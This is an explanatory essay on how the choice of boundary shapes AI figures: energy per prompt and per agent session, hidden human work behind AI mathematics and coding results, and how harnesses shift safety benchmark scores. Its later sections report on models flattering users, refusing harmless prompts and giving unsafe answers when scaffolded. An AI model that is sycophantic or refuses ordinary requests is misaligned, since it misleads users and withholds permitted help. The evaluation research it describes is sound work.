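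*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from Epoch AI, reports that final training runs made up less than 25% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the compute behind V3 cost more than $22 million, four times the famous figure, before any salaries. DeepSeek isn't one of the three companies, so this is only a guess at how much the famous figure leaves out.

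### Spreading the training cost over queries

A developer pays for training once and for running the model every time somebody uses it. To get a full cost per query, the developer has to spread the first cost over the second:

full cost per query = running cost per query + training cost ÷ number of queries in the model's lifetime

| Queries in the model's lifetime | Share of $5.576 million | Share of $22.3 million |
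|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5.6 cents | 22 cents |
| 1 billion | 0.56 cents | 2.2 cents |
| 100 billion | 0.0056 cents | 0.022 cents |

Widening the boundary from the final run to all research multiplies each query's share of the cost by four. Going from 100 million queries to 100 billion divides that share by a thousand, so for a popular model the number of queries matters much more than the disputed research costs. Nobody knows that number at launch, so any full cost per query published then depends on a forecast of use. A model that the company withdraws after a few months may prove expensive per query even if its training was cheap.

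Whether to include the training cost depends on the decision being made. A customer choosing whether to send one more query can ignore it, because the developer has already spent the money. A company deciding whether to build the next model has to include it, along with the cost of failed experiments. Averaging the cost over queries also assigns the same amount to a one-line question as to an agent's afternoon of work. Dividing by tokens would assign more of the cost to heavy users, though tokens are also a flawed unit.

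### From 0.10 to 0.24 watt-hours

Energy per prompt is the AI figure most like the energy accounts of fusion, because every input is in the same unit. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the electricity used by Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.10 watt-hours (Wh) by a narrow method resembling earlier studies and 0.24 Wh by a fuller one, an amount a television uses in just under nine seconds.

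| What Google counts | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work, in the most efficient 10% of data centres | | 0.10 Wh |
| The same chips, averaged over all data centres | 0.04 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh | 0.20 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and breakdowns | 0.02 Wh | 0.22 Wh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

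The first addition comes from counting more data centres rather than more kinds of equipment. The narrow method counts only the data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, to imitate a laboratory test in which the chips are always busy. Averaging over the whole fleet includes sites where the chips do less work for the same electricity. The ordinary processors and memory that the AI chips need to run account for a quarter of the full figure. The idle machines do nothing for any particular prompt, but without them users would have to wait when demand rose.

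Anyone quoting the table should be careful about how much of the gap they attribute to missing equipment, because the share depends on the order of the steps. In the order above, the change of sample adds 0.04 Wh and the equipment adds 0.10. But Elsworth and colleagues report that the other three items came to 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 Wh in the most efficient data centres. Adding those first gives 0.17 Wh, and moving to the whole fleet then adds 0.07, so the equipment and the sample each explain half of the gap. Both orders are correct, because inefficient data centres use more of every kind of equipment.

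The full figure still excludes model training, data storage, the user's phone or computer, and the internet connection that carries the prompt to Google. Elsworth and colleagues also leave out the network inside the data centre, which they estimate to be negligible for text. The study does not cover prompts that ask for pictures or video. Some of these exclusions follow from Google's rule of counting only what it controls, which suits a company trying to cut its own waste but is less suitable for a user who wants to know the total effect of asking a question.

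Google also uses "median" in an unusual sense. It calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and published the average for the model that served the middle prompt in that ranking. It didn't measure each prompt separately. Google prefers a median because a few very heavy prompts would distort an average. This is reasonable for describing ordinary use, but multiplying the median by the number of prompts doesn't give total consumption. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 150 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh, while the average is about 1.74 Wh, seven times as much.

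Converting the electricity into carbon emissions requires another boundary. The grids that supply Google emitted 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2024, but Google uses 94 grams after accounting for the clean energy it buys elsewhere. The same 0.24 Wh therefore produces about 0.08 grams by the grid figure or 0.02 grams by Google's. Accepting the lower figure means accepting that Google's purchases cancel the emissions of the power stations that supplied the electricity.

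Other estimates for chatbots are of similar size. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* puts the median for a query to a large model at 0.31 Wh, with half of all estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Ostrovsky gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The difference between 0.6 and 0.24 Wh can't be read as the energy of training, because the two figures also come from different models and methods. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query without saying what it covered. Elsworth and colleagues reasonably object that nobody can compare such a number with other estimates.

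### Choosing a functional unit for agents

Life-cycle assessment adds up the environmental effects of a product from its raw materials to its disposal. The analyst first chooses a functional unit, which is a stated amount of the service the product provides. For paint, one square metre of wall kept covered for ten years is a better unit than a litre, because one brand may cover twice the area of another and last twice as long. The system boundary determines which inputs go into the total, which the analyst then divides by the number of functional units.

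Elsworth and colleagues use "functional unit" differently, to mean the equipment they measured, which is one computer serving AI in a data centre. They report results per prompt, so the prompt is their functional unit in the usual sense. A prompt is a tolerable unit for short questions and answers, which resemble one another, but even these can change over time. Google reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. The energy needed for the same service fell that much only if the prompts and answers stayed similar, and users may well have begun asking for different things.

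One prompt to an agent can start anything from a single reply to hours of work. Couch (2026) objected in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that most public discussion concerned a "median query", and asked instead about a Claude Code session. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather published measurements of his own use in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* in August 2026. Over eight weeks, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code. These led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens and used an estimated 170 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, or about 600 times Google's figure.

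| Unit | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Message to a free chatbot, with a share of development | about 0.6 Wh | Ostrovsky |
| Median Claude Code session, ordinary use | about 41 Wh | Couch, as reported by Skeptical Science |
| Hausfather's average Claude Code prompt | 150 Wh (60 to 290) | Skeptical Science |
| Hausfather's median Claude Code session | 600 Wh (250 to 1,200) | Skeptical Science |

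The token counts come from Claude Code's own logs, but the energy use has to be estimated because Anthropic publishes no energy figures. Hausfather tried three published methods and got totals between about 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours for the eight weeks. He is an unusually heavy user who runs several agents at once on large data sets, so his results don't describe the typical customer. Still, even his lowest total is 250 times what he would have got by counting his prompts at the chatbot rate, which is about 0.3 kilowatt-hours.

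Sessions are no more uniform than prompts, since Hausfather's median session used about fifteen times as much energy as Couch's. According to Trellis, a July 2026 white paper from the carbon accounting company Watershed recommends reporting emissions per million tokens instead. A company that pays by the token can use that figure to estimate its total emissions, because the number of tokens grows with the amount of work.

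Comparing systems by energy per token can be misleading, though. Hausfather's agent use comes to about 53 Wh per million tokens, while a simple chat that uses 0.24 Wh for about a thousand tokens comes to 240 Wh per million. The agent therefore looks more than four times as efficient as the chatbot per token, but 600 times worse per prompt. Its energy per token is low mainly because 96% of Hausfather's tokens came from the agent rereading its stored context at every step, which takes much less energy than processing new text. An agent that reread context unnecessarily would use more electricity in total and still look better per token. The token count can also be wrong, because Claude Code's logs repeat each message's count on several lines, and adding up the lines more than doubles the total.

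For work that runs for hours, the closest thing to a square metre of painted wall is a finished task of a stated kind and quality. Failed attempts then have to count, exactly as they do with money:

energy per finished task = energy per attempt ÷ success rate

A 600 Wh session that succeeds half the time uses 1,200 Wh per finished task, so an agent that uses 800 Wh but nearly always succeeds would be the better choice. Energy per finished task can also be compared with the energy used to do the work another way. A 50-watt laptop takes twelve hours to use 600 Wh, so a 600 Wh agent session may save electricity if it saves a programmer two days at the keyboard, but not if it saves ten minutes. Hausfather's published figures include no success rate, so his energy per finished task is unknown.

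## Count the human work

Hausfather must have spent many hours typing prompts to Claude Code and reading its output. Counts of tokens, dollars and kilowatt-hours don't include that time. Human work is easy to overlook because people rarely log it and words such as "autonomous" suggest there was none.

### Work before, during and after a run

Before a run, people choose the task, put it into a form the system can use and set up the files and tools. They may also write the test used to judge the answer. During the run, they steer the system by answering questions, correcting mistakes or taking over the hard part. Afterwards, they check the result, repair it and decide whether to publish it.

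Choosing what to publish can change a claim without changing any result. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving each open problem it tries. A team that tries it on 60 problems can expect about three solutions, and can then truthfully announce that AI has solved three open problems. A team whose system solved three out of three could make the same announcement. Readers can't tell the two systems apart unless the teams also report how many problems they tried.

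The usual labels cover only part of this work. "Autonomous" normally means that nobody stepped in during the run, but people may have spent a week preparing for it and another week making repairs afterward. "Unaided" has the same gap, and it also leaves out how people picked the tasks they were willing to hand over. "Written by AI" identifies what produced the text, but not who decided what to write, how many drafts a person threw away, or whether anybody read the final one.

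### Mathematics from the Olympiad to open problems

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, AI developers have moved human work from one stage to another. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language, which for AlphaProof was Lean, where a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

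In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model read the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in plain language and kept to the students' time limits. Each solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. People no longer had to translate the problems into a formal language, but they did have to check the proofs, which were now in ordinary prose. The contest's own graders marked Gemini's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Google also still did some preparation, putting general advice about Olympiad problems into Gemini's instructions.

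Olympiad problems have known solutions, but the next two results answer questions that experts had failed to settle for decades. An AI model supplied the main idea in both.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to *n*², and computer scientists had based many other results on the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that hypothesis with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. It also refuted the matching hypothesis about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

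Claude discovered the algorithm behind both refutations. The two authors then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it, derived further consequences, and made the presentation accessible. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, so a computer did much of the checking that a referee would otherwise do.

People had done much of the work before Claude started. Claude's algorithm computes a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers, faster than anyone could before. It applies to 3SUM only because earlier researchers had proved that a fast enough method for a problem of this kind would also speed up 3SUM and shortest routes. They had mostly taken those links as evidence that the table problem was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. Claude found the step that the experts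 had missed, and that step became a famous result because of the links people had already proved.

The other result is an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted it in November 2026. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. In an account that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted on his blog, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Khanna, Putterman and Song verified, simplified and clarified the proof.

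That statement is unusually precise, but the word "intellectual" limits it to ideas. Someone could spend days restarting runs or asking for another attempt without contributing a mathematical idea. The statement settles who deserves credit for the ideas, but it doesn't give the number of hours people spent.

People who had no part in a run may also have to do some of the work that follows it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts that day. A count of results on the day of release would have included all seventeen manuscripts but none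 of the work of correcting them.

### Software gains shrink on the way to the user

Software companies keep detailed records of who changed what, so researchers can follow the human work more closely there. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured as merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared version.

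*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This separates the effect of the tools from company-wide changes, but it can't rule out that the keenest developers changed other habits when they took up AI.

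The company met its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this doubling to AI. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at the April level of use, but the size is uncertain. Their simplest model gives an average gain of 42% from adoption, while two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted give 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In code repositories from before 2022, the gain was 12%, which could be due to chance.

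The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, called reverts, did not rise. That is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, and people were looking less closely:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
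| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also grew, their number rose about ninefold. Part of the doubling therefore came from doing less of the human work that used to follow each change. This may have been a sensible way to save work, or it may only have postponed the work, depending on faults that may take years to appear.

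*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder version of the same shift in a wider survey, which covered public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among operators of fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

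A merged pull request still takes more work to become something a customer can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using records of when each one used AI. They matched AI users with similar developers and compared the two groups' output around the time of adoption. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

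The gains later in the process were much smaller. MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases, and LeadDev gives the same study's figures for lines of code and pull requests.

| Stage of output | Gain with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | up to 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% (20% in some accounts) |
| Total use of apps | no increase |

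The lower figure for releases comes from LeadDev and Quartz (2026). The last row comes from four app marketplaces, where the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in overall app use. With 741% more code and 20% more releases, each release would contain about seven times as much code as before (8.41 ÷ 1.2). Someone could accurately quote the top row of the same study to advertise these tools or the bottom row to dismiss them.

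Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input replaces another, and at 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The standard formula for two inputs with an elasticity of 0.25 is:

output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

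The equal weights are illustrative, and both efforts start at 1. Doubling the AI effort raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%, because human effort stays at 1. To raise output further, a company has to add people, speed up their remaining work or stop requiring that work. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly stopped requiring it, by turning code review over to software.

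### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

The leading AI companies publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Claude also led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, according to the company's own index. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, without anyone stepping in, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

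| Figure | What counts as the AI's work | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 90% | code that Claude wrote | all code contributions |
| Anthropic, 26% | tasks that Claude mostly completed from a broad prompt, under supervision | AI research and development, weighted by human working time |
| OpenAI, 46% | tasks that agents finished without intervention | two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers handed over |

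Writing code is only part of building a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which includes writing the code, and research. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would get less than twice as much done when AI writes 90% of the code, rather than ten times as much, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. The gain at the company He and colleagues studied was close to that guess. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-made, and output per developer had roughly doubled.

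The 26% figure covers more kinds of work but depends on more judgement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the index, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company built it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal July 2026 work records, messages and documents and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work, more than 90% involved at least collaboration with Claude, and none reached full autonomy.

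A separate copy of the same model isn't an independent judge, since it may misjudge what counts as leading in the same ways as the first. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of the tasks and publishing how often they agreed with Claude. The cut-off also exaggerates change, because a large category of work can pass from "collaboration" to "led" when Claude's share of it rises from just under half to just over half. The rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August probably reflects a real change, but Claude's contribution may not have grown 26-fold.

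OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks its researchers delegated. The rate was 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. People who learn which jobs an agent tends to fail at will stop assigning them, which raises the success rate even if the agent stays the same. They may also assign harder jobs, which would hide real progress. The rate varies widely by type of task, and OpenAI estimates 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

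For an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the October estimate does the same and one task in five is uncertain, agents could have finished from 37% to 57% of all tasks. In the six months before that post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Counting these assisted tasks as successes would therefore have more than doubled the total. OpenAI also states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

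Nobody can use the 26% and the 46% to rank the two companies. An agent that succeeds on 46% of delegated tasks does only 4.6% of a company's work if people delegate a tenth of it. A comment on Redwood Research's blog raises another problem with any figure for AI's share of the work. Having AI changes what work a company takes on. A researcher with cheap agents may run a hundred minor experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, and all of them count toward the total as AI work.

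Measures of progress avoid some of these problems because they are based on the resulting models. According to The Rundown AI's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Over roughly the same period, according to the company's filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. The 1.9 figure is closer to what an outsider wants to know, but METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

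### Net time saved

A developer's own impression is a poor guide to how much time AI saves. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI than on tasks where they weren't, but afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The tools in that trial are now far out of date. METR ran a second trial with newer ones and reported in February 2026 that returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considered this estimate unreliable because many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain may well have been larger.

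The time saved depends on the human work at every stage. Let *T* be the time a person would need to do the task by hand, *p* the share of attempts that succeed, and *h* the human time that each attempt takes for preparation, steering and checking. If the attempt fails, the person does the task by hand after all. The expected human time with AI is then *h* + (1 − *p*) × *T*. Subtracting this from *T* gives:

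net time saved = *p* × *T* − *h*

Suppose that writing the request for a three-hour research task takes 15 minutes and checking the result takes 30, with no steering in between. (These times are invented, because OpenAI's figures don't include them.) At OpenAI's success rate of 46%, the net saving is 0.46 × 180 − 45, or about 38 minutes, which is 21% of the time the task takes by hand. Most readers would expect a larger saving from a headline that 46% of such tasks now need no human help. If checking took 70 minutes, there would be a small loss instead. With 30 minutes of checking but the 25% success rate of model-serving code, a task of the same length would save no time.

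The formula is simple, and it can overstate or understate an agent's benefit. It assumes that the checker catches every failure, but a missed error may take up days of work later. It also treats a failed attempt as worthless, although half-finished work often saves somebody some time. And it counts only hours of human work. An agent may save 38 minutes in a run that costs more than that time is worth, so cost per success with checking is needed to measure the expense. An agent can also work through the night, so a project may finish sooner even when nobody's workload has fallen.

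### Giving people and AI the same support

Human experts also depend on other people's work. A doctoral student usually gets a problem from a supervisor, coauthors correct a mathematician's drafts, and referees check the final version. At the Olympiad, adults translate the problems into each student's language. At He and colleagues' company, people reviewed 89% of pull requests before the mandate, when programmers wrote nearly all of them by hand. A comparison that subtracts all such support from the AI's achievement but none from the person's uses a different system boundary for each.

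This objection is largely right. Suppose a colleague would have spent 20 minutes reviewing the three-hour task if a person had done it. Each success then replaces 200 minutes of human work, and the net saving rises from 38 minutes to 0.46 × 200 − 45, or 47. Only the extra human work that AI requires should count against it. At the company, pull requests with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The 20% is elapsed time and may include waiting, but the two figures suggest that the extra burden per change was modest, and the larger burden came from the number of changes.

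The objection also applies to the 3SUM result. A mathematician who found the algorithm would have relied on the same decades of published links between problems, and would not have received less credit for it. The same is true of having colleagues simplify the proof. Since the support is equal, Claude deserves the credit that a mathematician would get. The comparison with people is weaker for AlphaProof's 2024 result, because no student receives the problems in Lean or has three days to solve one.

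But equal support is the right standard only when the claim compares ability. A manager who wants to know how many people a project will need has to count all the hours, including those that a human expert would also have required. And if the claim is that a system can operate with nobody around, even ordinary review counts against it, because there would be no one to do it. (Whether the people who remain can oversee such a system well enough is a matter for its safety case.)

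Some support for people also helps with later work, while support for a model may not. Code review spreads knowledge among colleagues as well as catching faults, so a junior programmer who gets an hour of comments may need less help next year. A correction typed to an agent generally helps only with that one task, unless somebody saves it in the agent's instructions or the developer trains on it. Comparing the human and the model on a single task omits these later benefits, so the human appears to need more support than a longer comparison would show.

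Choosing which successes to report is the hardest kind of human work to equalise when comparing AI results with human ones. A company can set a model to work on hundreds of hard problems at once and announce only the ones it solves. Mathematicians don't publish their failed attempts either, and a famous proof may follow years of them, but a person can seriously attempt only a few hard problems in a career. Any report of an AI discovery should therefore give the number of attempts, even though nobody would ask this of a human author.

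## Choose the boundary for safety scores and safeguard tests

Researchers disagree about whether a model can be safe or unsafe by itself, or only as part of a system used for a particular purpose. The answer affects what a safety score should cover. If safety is a property of the model, a developer could test the model once before release, and the result would still hold after a customer added a harness, tools and other agents. But if safety depends mostly on the deployment, the customer would learn very little from that test about whether their own system is safe.

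### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends mostly on context. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. To be sure of never helping with phishing, the model would have to stop writing emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology, and a propagandist can request an accurate news summary and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, which work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

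They limited this claim to misuse, and thought it applied less strongly to accidents and bias. They also made an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. At first they listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but they withdrew it because a model can't tell whether the subject consented. Yet they still think that refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing to write any emails is not. By their own account, then, a model can sometimes prevent misuse without recognising which requests are bad. Refusing a whole class of requests is worthwhile when:

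share of harmful requests × harm prevented > share of harmless requests × benefit lost

Very many people have a legitimate need for help with emails. Few have a legitimate need for detailed help with making a pathogen more contagious, and the possible harm is vast, so a refusal may be justified even if the model knows nothing about the user. A refusal prevents less harm if the attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to measure the risk a model adds to what already exists.

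Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor less than the titles suggest, because they also denied that training models to refuse was useless. O'Keefe discusses where to put a safeguard, while they mostly discuss where to assess safety. Changing the model can make a system safer, but testing the model alone can't show whether the system is safe.

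The argument from missing context has also become weaker for agents. A model asked to write one email gets almost no information about the attack, but an agent that carries out an entire break-in has access to the target, the stolen passwords and the files it copies. The agent still may not be able to tell a crime from a security test that the network's owner ordered.

Safety engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the assessment of a general-purpose model "upstream" safety and the assessment of a product in its place of use "downstream" safety. A test of a humanoid robot alone would miss how its risks and the protections it needs differ between settings. In a care home, the robot has to limit the force it uses on frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance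 workers, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Car makers have a procedure for analysing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this procedure difficult to apply even to an electric motor, because a car might have one motor on the rear axle, one for each wheel or some other arrangement, and the analysts had to consider every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. McDermid and colleagues would still keep upstream tests, but use them to find the ways a model tends to fail, so that downstream engineers could trace those failures through a particular product.

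### Four safety benchmarks in three harnesses

Researchers can measure how much a safety score changes when the model's surroundings change. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from early 2026 on four safety benchmarks, first without a harness and then in three harnesses, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

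- BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions about a short passage.
- TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, test whether it refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.
- A sycophancy benchmark tests whether it agrees with opinions that the user has just expressed.

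The ReAct harness gave the model a calculator, a text search and a notepad. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could then revise it once. In the map-reduce harness, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the same model (the "workers") answered them, and a final call combined their answers.

Without a harness, 75.9% of answers counted as safe. The rate was 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

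The loss came largely from a change in the questions. Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice, but when the models split a question into parts, they almost always dropped the answer options. Gringras recorded 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in none of the inputs to the first worker, three to the second and five to the third. The workers were therefore answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to fit their answers to options the workers had never seen.

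To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker and ran five models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ.

| Model | Safe answers without a harness | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
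| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The share due to the options alone is less certain, because the restored version also told the workers to consider them. Two smaller comparisons support the same explanation. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the loss. Gringras also tried the map-reduce chain in LangChain, a commercial toolkit whose workers see the original question. With that chain, DeepSeek lost 4 points on 50 BBQ questions, compared with 28 in his own version, so two harnesses of the same named type can evidently affect safety scores very differently.

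The 7.3-point loss also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. With map-reduce, the score fell by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and by about 8 on BBQ, but it rose by 8.4 on XSTest and OR-Bench and hardly changed on sycophancy. Gringras averaged over all the answers, so the two longest benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, counted most. Giving each benchmark equal weight would make the loss about 5 points.

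Even the higher scores on XSTest and OR-Bench aren't clearly an improvement. Three-quarters of those prompts are harmless, so a harness that makes a model refuse less often, whether or not the prompt is dangerous, tends to raise its score. Map-reduce cut GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless prompts from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is better for its users, but it also cut Llama 4's refusals of dangerous prompts from 94.4% to 83.2%.

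### What the small averages hide

ReAct and the critic each lowered the average by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. But the ReAct result is weak evidence about agents, because that harness called the model again only if the model used a tool. Among the runs with a record of whether it did, only about a quarter used one, and the rest were close to an ordinary question and answer. None of the tools could reach the outside world, so the experiment can't show whether a model stays equally safe when it can browse the web or send email.

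The critic's small average effect combines changes in opposite directions. On BBQ passages that don't contain the answer, where the unbiased reply is that it can't be determined, the critic raised the score from 96.8% to 98.6%. On passages that do contain the answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a later experiment, models replied "unknown" more often when the instructions pressed them hard to look for bias, even though the passage gave the answer, which may explain these results. Whether this counts as safer depends on the application. For example, a hiring tool that ignores a candidate's stated qualifications isn't very useful, even if it is unbiased.

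The models differed most on sycophancy. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 32.2% of answers, down from 49.0%, while Llama 4 improved from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over five models rose by only 0.4 points, so a reader who saw only the average would have missed both changes. Gringras discarded Gemini's sycophancy results because an older model had supplied the answers.

One possible explanation is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics or opinions. Opus resisted in 18.7% of cases when they did and 46.0% when they didn't. Llama 4 showed a similar gap but repeated these details about half as often as Opus, so its workers more often answered without knowing what the user wanted to hear. This explanation is tentative because Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and the questions where a model repeated the user's views may have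 differed in other ways.

Some of the measured loss comes from unreadable replies rather than unsafe behaviour. Gringras counted a multiple-choice reply as unsafe if the scoring software couldn't find an answer in it, which happened in 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce replies and 0.3% of its replies without a harness. Excluding these replies reduces Opus's loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. A customer whose software needs a readable answer may want to count unreadable replies, but they aren't evidence of bias or dishonesty.

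Opus 4.6 was also the main model Gringras used to build the testing software, which could have favoured it in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus, the average map-reduce loss is 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on Opus.

### Why question format mattered more than most harnesses

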